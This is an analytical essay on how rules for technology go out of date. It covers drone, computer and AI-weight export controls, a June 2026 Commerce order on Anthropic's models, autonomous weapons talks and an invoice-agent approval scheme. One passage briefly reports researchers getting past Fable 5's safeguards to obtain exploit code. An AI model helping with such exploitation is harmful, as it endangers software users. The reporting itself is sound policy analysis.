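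That further change came on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The MTCR covers delivery systems "other than manned aircraft", so a drone falls under it because it has no pilot. Supporters of the change argue that this distinction is no longer useful. CSIS points out that Ukraine was flying Turkish drones, not American ones, when Russia invaded in February 2022. It argues that the restrictions encouraged allies to build their own drones and left sales to China, which attaches fewer conditions to their use. CSIS would go further and presume approval of missile exports to close allies.

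The case against the 2025 change is that a large drone can still carry a simple nuclear weapon 300 km, which the limit was meant to prevent. Other members can also now reinterpret the guidelines as freely as the United States did. The 500 kg and 300 km figures are still in the text, but exporters can no longer use them to predict how Washington will decide. Shared rules that are hard to amend often carry this risk, because a government that can't change the wording may stop applying it as written. Drafters can at least record the reason for each figure beside it, so that later officials can check whether the reason still holds.

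### Drone flight times

The American list also has an entry for less powerful drones that are designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's direct natural sight and can stay in the air long enough. Until August 2026, the national security controls began at 30 minutes of flight time, and Steptoe notes that the entry covered most drones on the commercial market. The new rule raised the threshold to three hours and dropped a second test, based on the ability to cope with gusts of wind.

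BIS made the change because drones it had once considered sensitive were now available almost anywhere. It had taken a smaller step in January, when an interim rule made it easier to export commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members (BIS cited their "broad foreign availability"). Most exports of drones with less than three hours' endurance now need no licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) kept its controls on military users. It also kept the stricter controls on short-flight drones carrying certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, since a buyer could otherwise get a sensitive camera by removing it from a cheap drone.

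The condition about the operator's sight is an early form of autonomy trigger, although a pilot watching a video feed may still control every movement. BIS kept it unchanged while raising the flight-time figure sixfold. The condition was still clear, but most commercial drones met it, so the flight-time figure had to separate unusual drones from ordinary ones almost by itself. A rule for AI agents that "can act while nobody is watching" would probably become less selective in the same way. In 2023 it would have covered a few experimental products, and now it would cover most coding agents.

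### Computer performance limits

American limits on computer exports needed updating much more often. In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced separate limits for four groups of countries. One group included China, Russia and India. The table gives the performance levels, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), above which exports to that group needed a licence.

| Announced | Limit for military buyers | Limit for civilian buyers |
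|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every eleven months. Officials were trying to keep it above the machines that buyers could easily get elsewhere, since licensing those would burden exporters without denying anyone a computer. But the work that concerned officials, such as designing nuclear weapons, did not become harder, so a machine powerful enough to help with a weapon design in 1995 was still powerful enough in 2002, when it was far below the limit. Officials kept the rule workable by raising the limit as the market advanced, but they gradually gave up its original purpose.

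A 1997 law slowed the updates by requiring the president to report to Congress and wait 180 days before raising the computer performance level at which exporters had to notify the government of a sale. If computers were improving as fast as the limits rose, ordinary machines became almost 50% more powerful during each wait. Congress cut the period to 60 days in 2000.

Buyers could also link many permitted computers into a cluster. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective because they were based only on the performance of individual machines. In 2006 the United States replaced the unit of measurement itself, MTOPS, after about fifteen years of use.

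### The control on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and private models less powerful than the best downloadable one. The limit would therefore have risen as public models improved, without anyone amending the rule, though officials would have needed an agreed way to compare two models.

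Nobody found out how well this worked, because in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the wider AI export rule that included the control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department's reason, which was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

Later evidence suggests that the figure would have become outdated. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published data on the training of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new standards of performance, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN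 (2026) points out that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. However, a commenter on that post noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded that figure, in which case the 2025 control would still have covered the models that most worried the government.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argues that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would by itself miss some capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

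As technology improved, the computer limits came to cover too much, while the weight control would have come to cover too little. Faster hardware pushed ordinary computers over the export limits, and their makers complained until officials raised the limits. Better algorithms let capable models stay below 10^26, and companies rarely complain that a rule fails to cover them, so regulators need to look for these gaps themselves. That is hard because most laboratories keep their training figures secret. McCandlish reports that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's figures, so a regulator relying on public estimates could have believed that the limit covered models it missed.

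### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

When the Commerce Department did restrict an AI model, it did so by writing to the developer, without using a published figure. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards that got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

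The order restricting foreigners' access took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone worldwide.

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

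Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger justified the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the government had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The administration also maintained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Outsiders can check Anthropic's argument more easily because the government has not published its evaluation, but Anthropic had an obvious interest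 in the result.

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later the department withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks in his letter, according to DW. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. The company restored access on 1 July.

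Lawyers and legislators raised several objections:

- The January 2025 rule had covered model weights. Commerce had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item, and its letter did not identify which controlled goods or software the model was needed to develop, produce or use.
- BIS opinions still in force at the time held that using software remotely was not an export.
- The regulation on military intelligence is tied to specific countries, but the order applied to foreign persons from every country.
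- The 2018 Act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. Four members of Congress asked whether the department had complied, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said that is-informed letters did not require one. The objection about countries looks the most serious. The regulation that let BIS act by letter concerns particular countries. The power over emerging technologies could support a wider control but requires a slower procedure. The department arguably combined the speed of the first with the breadth of the second. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

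### Speed and predictability

The government acted three days after the models' release, whereas the American rule on intrusion software took about eight years. An is-informed letter can be this quick because, as Lawfare notes, it takes effect without a public comment period. The government can also reverse it quickly, and this one lasted 18 days. If a model could help people attack banks or power grids, waiting even a few months for a published limit might be dangerous.

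The drawback is that nobody else can tell what the rule is. The members of Congress asked whether other companies' models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard. Without those answers, a developer can't know whether its next release is lawful, or what to change if it isn't. Customers are affected too. A maintenance firm that had built its service on Fable 5 would have lost its agent on a Friday evening, with no time to find a replacement.

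Some of this uncertainty may be useful to the government. The president's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for showing officials new models before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. The Center for American Progress calls the result an emerging de facto licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Such pressure may well produce cooperation, but it works best on companies already talking to the government. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the repeated changes of course.

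Mayer Brown suggests how the government could move from a private letter to a public rule. Once officials know which technical properties worry them, they could publish a temporary control in the series that contained entry 0D521. Other developers would then at least know where the limit was while the government worked on a lasting control.

### How quickly rules for AI agents would age

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take a person. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people nearly five hours, according to a passage from Anthropic's research quoted by Ftrain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the following spring METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the most its tests could measure. An eight-hour limit set in December 2025 would have been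 comfortably above the best result at the time, but a model would have passed it within about five months.

Another problem with tying a limit to this measure is that the measure is becoming less useful. *My picture of the present in AI* describes METR's older set of tasks as mostly saturated, meaning the best models score too high to be told apart. Results also depend on how much computing an agent may use during the test. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising this allowance changes both the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and the apparent speed of progress. A rule based on a test score therefore has to specify that allowance. Past trends are also an unreliable guide to how long a limit will stay useful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities had grown almost twice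 as fast over two years as over the previous two.

These figures measure capability, and an agent that can do work that would take a person 16 hours may still stop every minute to ask permission. A limit on how long agents may run unattended would depend more on customers' habits, which are also changing quickly, as the growth in Claude Code's longest turns showed.

A level of autonomy defined by what a person does should last much longer. An engineer who has to approve a change before it takes effect is doing the same job however good the agent becomes. But the number of agents at each level will change, as happened with drones that can fly out of sight. If a law requires outside audits of every agent that works without approval, and most firms switch approval off, there may be far too few auditors. The legislature would then have to add another condition, such as access to important systems,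 to limit audits to the agents that matter.

Bans on effects go out of date even more slowly. "Do not interrupt the water supply" will mean the same thing when agents are ten times as capable. But a list of banned effects can omit some that should be on it. The EU took almost two years to add sexual deepfakes to its prohibitions, and the listing of Novichok agents took a little longer. These delays are long for victims, but the rest of the list remains usable in the meantime, whereas a numerical limit on autonomy that is five months out of date may be wrong for every product on the market. A list of named machines goes out of date faster than a list of effects because it needs a new entry whenever a customer installs a pump controller.

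### Review dates, expiry clauses and delegated updating

A review date obliges somebody to reconsider a rule but leaves it in force meanwhile. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, which uses the 10^26 figure, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The legislature still has to act on the advice. A yearly review is probably frequent enough for a list of forbidden effects but too slow for a limit measured in hours or steps. For such a limit, the drafter can add events that trigger an early review, such as a model reaching the top of the test on which the limit depends, or more than half of the products on the market exceeding the limit.

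An expiry clause ends the rule unless somebody renews it, which guards against rules that survive only because nobody gets round to repealing them. It also rewards delay, since a company that dislikes the rule gains if nobody renews it in time, as happened with entry 0D521. If officials expect to loosen a limit over time, the drafter can reverse this incentive by keeping the old, stricter figure in force until they approve a new one. Suppliers then have a reason to provide evidence quickly. That doesn't work for a limit like 10^26, which becomes laxer in practice as algorithms improve, because the companies it covers would be happy to keep the old figure. For such a limit, a lower figure could apply automatically if officials miss the review.

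Delegated updating lets an official or agency change part of a rule without new legislation. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can change the 10^25 figure for general-purpose models unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. The Commission has no such power over the prohibitions in Article 5, so adding two practices in 2026 took a legislative amendment. This division is sensible because engineers can judge whether a figure still identifies the most capable models, but what to prohibit is a political choice.

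The June order shows what limits the delegation needs. The law should state the purpose that any new figure must serve, and require the agency to publish its evidence and give notice. In an emergency, the agency can skip the notice, but it should have to publish within, say, seven days a test that other companies can apply to their own products, without details that would help an attacker. An automatic expiry after 30 days would also be useful, though it would have made no difference to the June order, which the government withdrew after 18 days.

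The maintenance firm and its customers can do much the same in a contract. Every three months, an independent auditor could reset the limit of ten unapproved changes to a number between five and thirty, while any change to the ban on touching pump controllers would require both parties' signatures. The limit is capped at thirty because the firm may be paying the auditor, who would then usually agree to repeated requests for small increases.

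## Using both kinds of rule together for weapons

Most rules in the law of war restrict types of action. Soldiers may attack a tank but not a school, and they may not shoot an enemy who is surrendering. These rules apply to every weapon, but they assume that a person judges whether each target is lawful. When a weapon picks its own targets, no person makes that judgement at the moment of attack, so governments have also spent more than a decade discussing limits on autonomy.

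Neither kind of rule is adequate alone for weapons. A ban on attacking civilians doesn't settle how much a commander must know, before launching a weapon, about where it will strike. A ban on firing without human approval would outlaw guns that protect warships by firing automatically at incoming missiles, which may leave the crew only seconds to react.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and in 2016 the member states decided to set up a formal expert group.

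### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty with two tiers. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains that the first tier would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and the second would restrict the rest. Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for human supervisors who can intervene and switch a weapon off in time.

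| Part of the proposal | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| It covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | Autonomy |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Action-type |
| Ban on weapons with unpredictable effects | Neither; it depends on what users can foresee |
| Limits on the types of target | Action-type |
| Limits on duration and number of attacks | Autonomy, since they cap what the weapon does between human decisions |
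| Limits on area and situation | Mostly action-type, though a smaller area also leaves the weapon fewer choices |
| Human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off | Autonomy |

A weapon's autonomy determines whether the treaty applies to it, and its target then largely determines whether the treaty bans or restricts it. For example, a drone that chose its own targets could not fire at an enemy soldier, though a remote pilot still could.

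The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers wording for the ban, which would cover weapons designed or used so that "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person sets them off, and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. The test is what the weapon detects rather than whom it kills, so a munition that recognises tanks would be allowed even though it would probably kill the crew. This test is less arbitrary than it may seem, because an engineer can examine a target profile before anyone uses the weapon, but nobody can list its victims in advance.

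The main argument for the ban is that a person who is a lawful target can stop being one in a moment. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists.

For other weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. A warship is much less likely to change status, so attacking it lawfully requires less judgement.

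The July 2026 draft, which the expert group considered in its final session, contained neither target rule. The group's working text from the previous winter, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have restricted these weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. The July draft dropped the restriction on targets but kept a requirement for human judgement and control and a ban on use where the effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. The ICRC still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, though without the target rules much of it restated existing law.

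### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The December 2025 working text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon counts even if a person set its target parameters beforehand or someone uses it only to destroy objects.

The experts revised this wording before adopting their final report on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript published by the UN, the chair explained that the words "is capable of" govern the new definition, which does not depend on a weapon's primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered and rejected proposals to base the definition on these. Nigeria, an observer at the talks, supported a test based on capacity because it was "clear, functional, and technologically neutral",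 according to another UN transcript.

The chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that personnel have identified, from a class of targets within which the weapon itself selects. Weapons that select within a class are covered, which implies that weapons that can only attack a group their operators have picked may not be.

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

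The directive prohibits neither category. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, provided they target only equipment. The drafters used the type of target to decide when autonomy was safe enough to skip the review.

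In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated, which suggests that the 2023 versions were still in use then. The department can revise its directive without Congress, so contracts that cite it should name the version.

### A loitering munition and a missile-defence system

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target. Suppose one model lets an operator choose a vehicle on a video screen, and optional software lets the drone search for targets on its own. The table compares this drone with a missile-defence system that fires automatically while an operator watches.

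| Weapon as used | UN experts' definition | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition attacks the vehicle its operator chose, with no search software installed | Probably outside | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Outside |
| Munition searches an area for enemy radars | Covered | Autonomous; senior review | Allowed, with limits on area, duration and supervision |
| Munition searches an area for people | Covered | Autonomous; senior review | Banned |
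| Missile defence protects a staffed base | Covered | Autonomous, but exempt from the review | Allowed, with limits |

The two definitions agree on all four cases, although they lead to very different duties. They are harder to apply if the munition has the search software installed but the army orders its operators not to use it. The UN definition covers this munition because it is capable of searching alone. Under the directive, a manufacturer could argue that the munition is "intended" only for targets an operator has selected, but an official could answer that it still "can" select its own.

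It is also unclear whether a munition is "capable" of selecting targets if it would first need a ten-minute software update. A treaty could settle this as the American chip controls did, by also covering weapons that users can configure to select targets. That rule would cover many remotely controlled drones, so it would make more sense to use it to require record-keeping than to ban weapons.

Missile defence is the strongest case for allowing autonomy against a narrow class of targets, but it still carries risk. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery with human operators shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members after the system classified the jet as an incoming missile. A rule that limits attacks to missiles protects aircraft only if the radar and the people watching it can tell the two apart.

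### The November 2026 review conference

The experts' September report gave CCW members an agreed text to build on. According to a UN transcript of the preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report recommended that the November conference endorse the agreed elements, without prejudging whether they would become binding, and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

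Most countries wanted to go further. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish the draft in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

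The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate legally binding rules. Members agreed that the experts would keep drafting until 2028, but left them to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The experts' mandate is to develop an instrument by consensus. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

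Supporters argued that more discussion would settle nothing. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had already forced last-minute changes and deletions in the September text, and that only work towards a concrete outcome could resolve the remaining issues.

Russia told the same meeting that the law of war already applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes, and it argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, the United States also considers existing law sufficient and prefers voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Israel has long taken a similar view of existing law. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition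 from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

CCW decisions need consensus, so the majority can't override these objections. The majority could instead write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. That would probably produce clearer rules, including the ban on targeting people. But the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of both treaties and would almost certainly stay out of this one.

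Governments disagree about autonomy even where they have agreed on wording. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that references to human control don't require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. One government could therefore take "human judgement and control" to mean that a person approves each strike, while another could take it to mean that a person approves the mission. Negotiators would do better to specify what the person must see and decide, even if fewer governments accept the result.

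### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can impose limits by contract without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic, whose Claude models the US military was using on classified networks, tried to keep two such limits in early 2026. They ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions, and Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. That day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts its role in military contracts.

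Both sides said they did not disagree about current operations. The department said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful missions the military could carry out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement on 26 February that the law had not caught up with AI, and that a supplier could reasonably refuse to let its product be used for tasks it couldn't perform safely.

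| | Surveillance limit | Autonomous weapons limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Action-type | Autonomy, applied to one kind of action |
| Anthropic's reason | AI can assemble lawfully bought data into a detailed picture of anyone's life | Today's models aren't reliable enough |
| The department's reply | Existing law already forbids mass surveillance | Existing law and policy already govern these weapons |
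| Main uncertainty | Whether analysing purchased data counts as surveillance | What a person must decide before a strike |
| What could end the objection | A change in the law | Evidence that the models are reliable |

The surveillance dispute was mainly about which practices the ban covered. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law would still have allowed the practice that worried Anthropic most. The weapons limit was more temporary, since Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable.

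OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and the published wording of the two limits differs. After criticism, the parties added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans that mentions commercially acquired personal data. This names the disputed practice, although "intentionally" is open to interpretation. The weapons clause forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and OpenAI says later policy changes won't weaken the clause. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so the clause may forbid very little.

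A limit on autonomy with no exceptions would also have covered missile defence. The Washington Post reported that officials had asked whether Claude could help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Anthropic said it had agreed to allow missile defence. The two sides gave conflicting accounts of the conversation. A written exception for unmanned incoming missiles would have kept missile defence out of the dispute.

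Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California blocked the president's order and one version of the supply-chain designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under another statute. After those rulings, Anthropic could work with other agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts. Both rulings were provisional, and neither settled whether the two limits were good policy, because the cases concerned how the government had punished a supplier for insisting on them.

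### What could be verified

An army can change whether a person or software decides to fire without changing anything visible. The loitering munition in the table looks the same whether or not its search software is installed, and one update could convert a whole stockpile overnight. An inspector can't detect this change by counting missiles or measuring their range.

Inspectors can sometimes confirm from a weapon's hardware that it is autonomous. A munition with no radio link can't receive human approval after launch, so it selects any targets after that on its own. Inspectors can rarely confirm that a weapon isn't autonomous, because a munition with a radio may never use it.

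A weapon's sensors limit what it can target. A munition that can only home in on radar signals can't hunt people, whatever software its owner installs, but the owner of one with a camera can switch its targets from tanks to people by installing a new AI model. To make a ban on targeting people verifiable, a treaty could favour sensors that can't detect them, though armies would resist giving up cameras.

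Restricting where the AI model runs is a weaker check. OpenAI argues that keeping its models in data centres, rather than on the weapons themselves, helps prevent their use in fully autonomous weapons. This stops a drone from carrying the model, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send their coordinates.

After an attack, investigators can usually establish what the weapon hit, but they need the attacking military's records to find out whether a person chose the target. The military could store operators' commands in a form that reveals later changes and release them to investigators after a suspected violation. Even with these records, investigators could not rule out that operators had approved targets without evaluating them.

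The UN text provides for little of this. The December 2025 version calls for legal reviews of new weapons and significant modifications, but governments conduct their own reviews and share their practices voluntarily. It requires internal investigations of incidents but doesn't provide for outside inspectors. Türkiye stated that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data. Reviewing modifications is still worthwhile, because somebody has to justify an update that removes the operator, at least to their own government.

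### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This rule about autonomy covers one decision about one kind of weapon, so the two governments didn't have to define autonomous weapons in general or agree on how closely to supervise drones.

Agreement was easier because the commitment is narrow and neither leader wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. The narrow scope should also help the commitment last, since "the decision to use nuclear weapons" will mean much the same however capable AI becomes. But the commitment is a political statement, not a treaty, and it has no inspections. Neither government is likely to let the other examine its launch systems, because what inspectors learned could help an attacker disable them.

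The commitment also doesn't cover what happens before the decision. An AI system could interpret the warning data and report that an attack was under way, leaving the president six minutes to respond. A human would still decide, but would have little chance of noticing a mistake.

The 2022 American policy addresses this better. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to warnings and advice, though it is less clear which actions are "critical". A stronger joint commitment could require people to check any warning against a second, independent source before it reaches a leader. It would still cover only nuclear weapons, and each government could adopt it without showing the other how its systems work.

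## Drafting a combined rule for a commercial AI agent

A company can write a combined rule for its own AI agent without waiting for a treaty. The example below uses an imaginary company and made-up figures.

The company uses an agent to pay its invoices. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day, most of them minor, such as opening an email or matching an invoice to an order. But 600 are payments, 180 of them for 1,000 euros or more, and another 20 change the supplier list or a supplier's bank details. A person takes 30 seconds to review one action.

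### Three versions and four tests

The company's lawyer drafts three versions of the rule:

- **Recipient ban:** *The agent must not pay anyone who is not an approved recipient.*
- **Full approval:** *A person must approve every action before the agent takes it.*
- **Selective approval:** *A person must approve any action that is hard to reverse before the agent takes it.*

The recipient ban is an action-type rule, and full approval is an autonomy-graded rule with a single level. Selective approval combines the two, because the agent's next action determines whether a person has to be involved. The company treats payments of 1,000 euros or more and changes to the supplier list as hard to reverse. Together these account for 200 actions a day, or 2% of the total.

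The lawyer tests each version against an ordinary day and three possible failures. In the first, a fraudster poses as a known supplier and emails a 900-euro invoice with a new bank account. In the second, somebody splits a 5,000-euro payment into six parts of about 833 euros each. In the third, the reviewer approves everything.

| Test | Recipient ban | Full approval | Selective approval |
|---|---|---|---|
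| Ordinary day | No review of payments | About 83 hours of review | 100 minutes of review |
| Mistaken recipient | Fails if the list contains only names | Works if the reviewer notices the new account | Fails, because 900 euros is under the limit |
| Split payment | Allows it, with or without the split | Reviews every part, but perhaps with a different person each time | Fails, because each part is under the limit |
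| Reviewer approves everything | Still blocks unlisted recipients, unless the same person keeps the list | Fails | Fails |

Full approval would take eleven people working eight hours a day without a break. They would spend nearly all that time on harmless actions, which causes reviewers to stop paying attention. Any amendment that fixed this would turn the rule into selective approval, so the lawyer drops full approval and works on the other two.

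### Fixing the mistaken recipient

The 900-euro payment exposes a flaw in the term "hard to reverse". Money sent to a thief is about as hard to recover whether the amount is 900 euros or 9,000, so the 1,000-euro limit really measures how much the company can afford to lose. Reviewing all 600 payments would take five hours a day. It's cheaper to amend the recipient ban so that "recipient" means a bank account instead of a name:

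*The agent may pay an invoice only into the account listed for the supplier named in the matching order. Only an employee may change the list.*

The second sentence stops the agent from approving its own recipients. European payment law has a similar arrangement. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank must run a strong identity check when a customer creates or changes a list of trusted recipients, but may skip it for later payments to anyone on the list.

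The company therefore has time to check changes to the list carefully. If an employee spends five minutes on each of the 20 daily changes, phoning the supplier on a number the company already had, the checks take 100 minutes a day instead of ten.

### Fixing the split payment

The obvious amendment is a cumulative limit, but its wording matters a lot. Under the same European rules, for example, a bank may skip the identity check for an online payment of up to 30 euros if the customer's previous payments since the last check total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five.

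Suppose the company copied the second option. The sixth part of the split payment has only five payments before it, so all six would go through. The first option works better, but the word "previous" leaves the current payment out of the total. With a limit of 1,000 euros, the agent could make two payments of 833 euros before anyone stopped the third. The lawyer therefore includes the current payment:

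*A person must approve any payment that would bring the total paid to that supplier since its last approved payment to 1,000 euros or more.*

Under the amendment, the second part of the payment needs approval, and the reviewer should see the total of 1,667 euros as well as the 833 euros requested. The amendment applies whether the supplier, an employee or the agent split the payment, and nobody has to prove why it was split.

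It also adds work on ordinary days. If the 420 smaller payments average 250 euros, they total 105,000 euros a day. Each extra review accounts for at least 1,000 euros of that, so there are at most 105 extra reviews a day on average, which would take about 53 minutes.

Somebody could still divide one bill among several approved suppliers. EU money-laundering law addresses a similar problem. Banks must generally check a customer's identity for one-off transactions of 10,000 euros or more, and criminals could avoid the check by splitting a transaction into payments just below that figure, according to AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026), a consultation paper from the EU's anti-money-laundering authority. The law therefore treats separate payments within a set period as linked if they have an "identical or similar origin, destination and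 purpose" or share other important features.

The paper proposes criteria for spotting linked payments, but meeting one would not prove a link, and payments could be linked without meeting any. Banks complained of "significant legal and operational uncertainty" in the European Banking Federation's *EBF feedback on the AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on business relationships* (2026). A bank's compliance staff can discuss a doubtful case, but payment software must be given a yes-or-no test. The lawyer's rule therefore adds payments under the same order to the running total and leaves "similar purpose" for an auditor to check afterwards.

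### Acts that no approval can authorise

Neither amendment stops a reviewer from approving everything. The company can test reviewers with planted false invoices, but finding a careless reviewer may take weeks. The company also needs limits that still apply when a reviewer fails.

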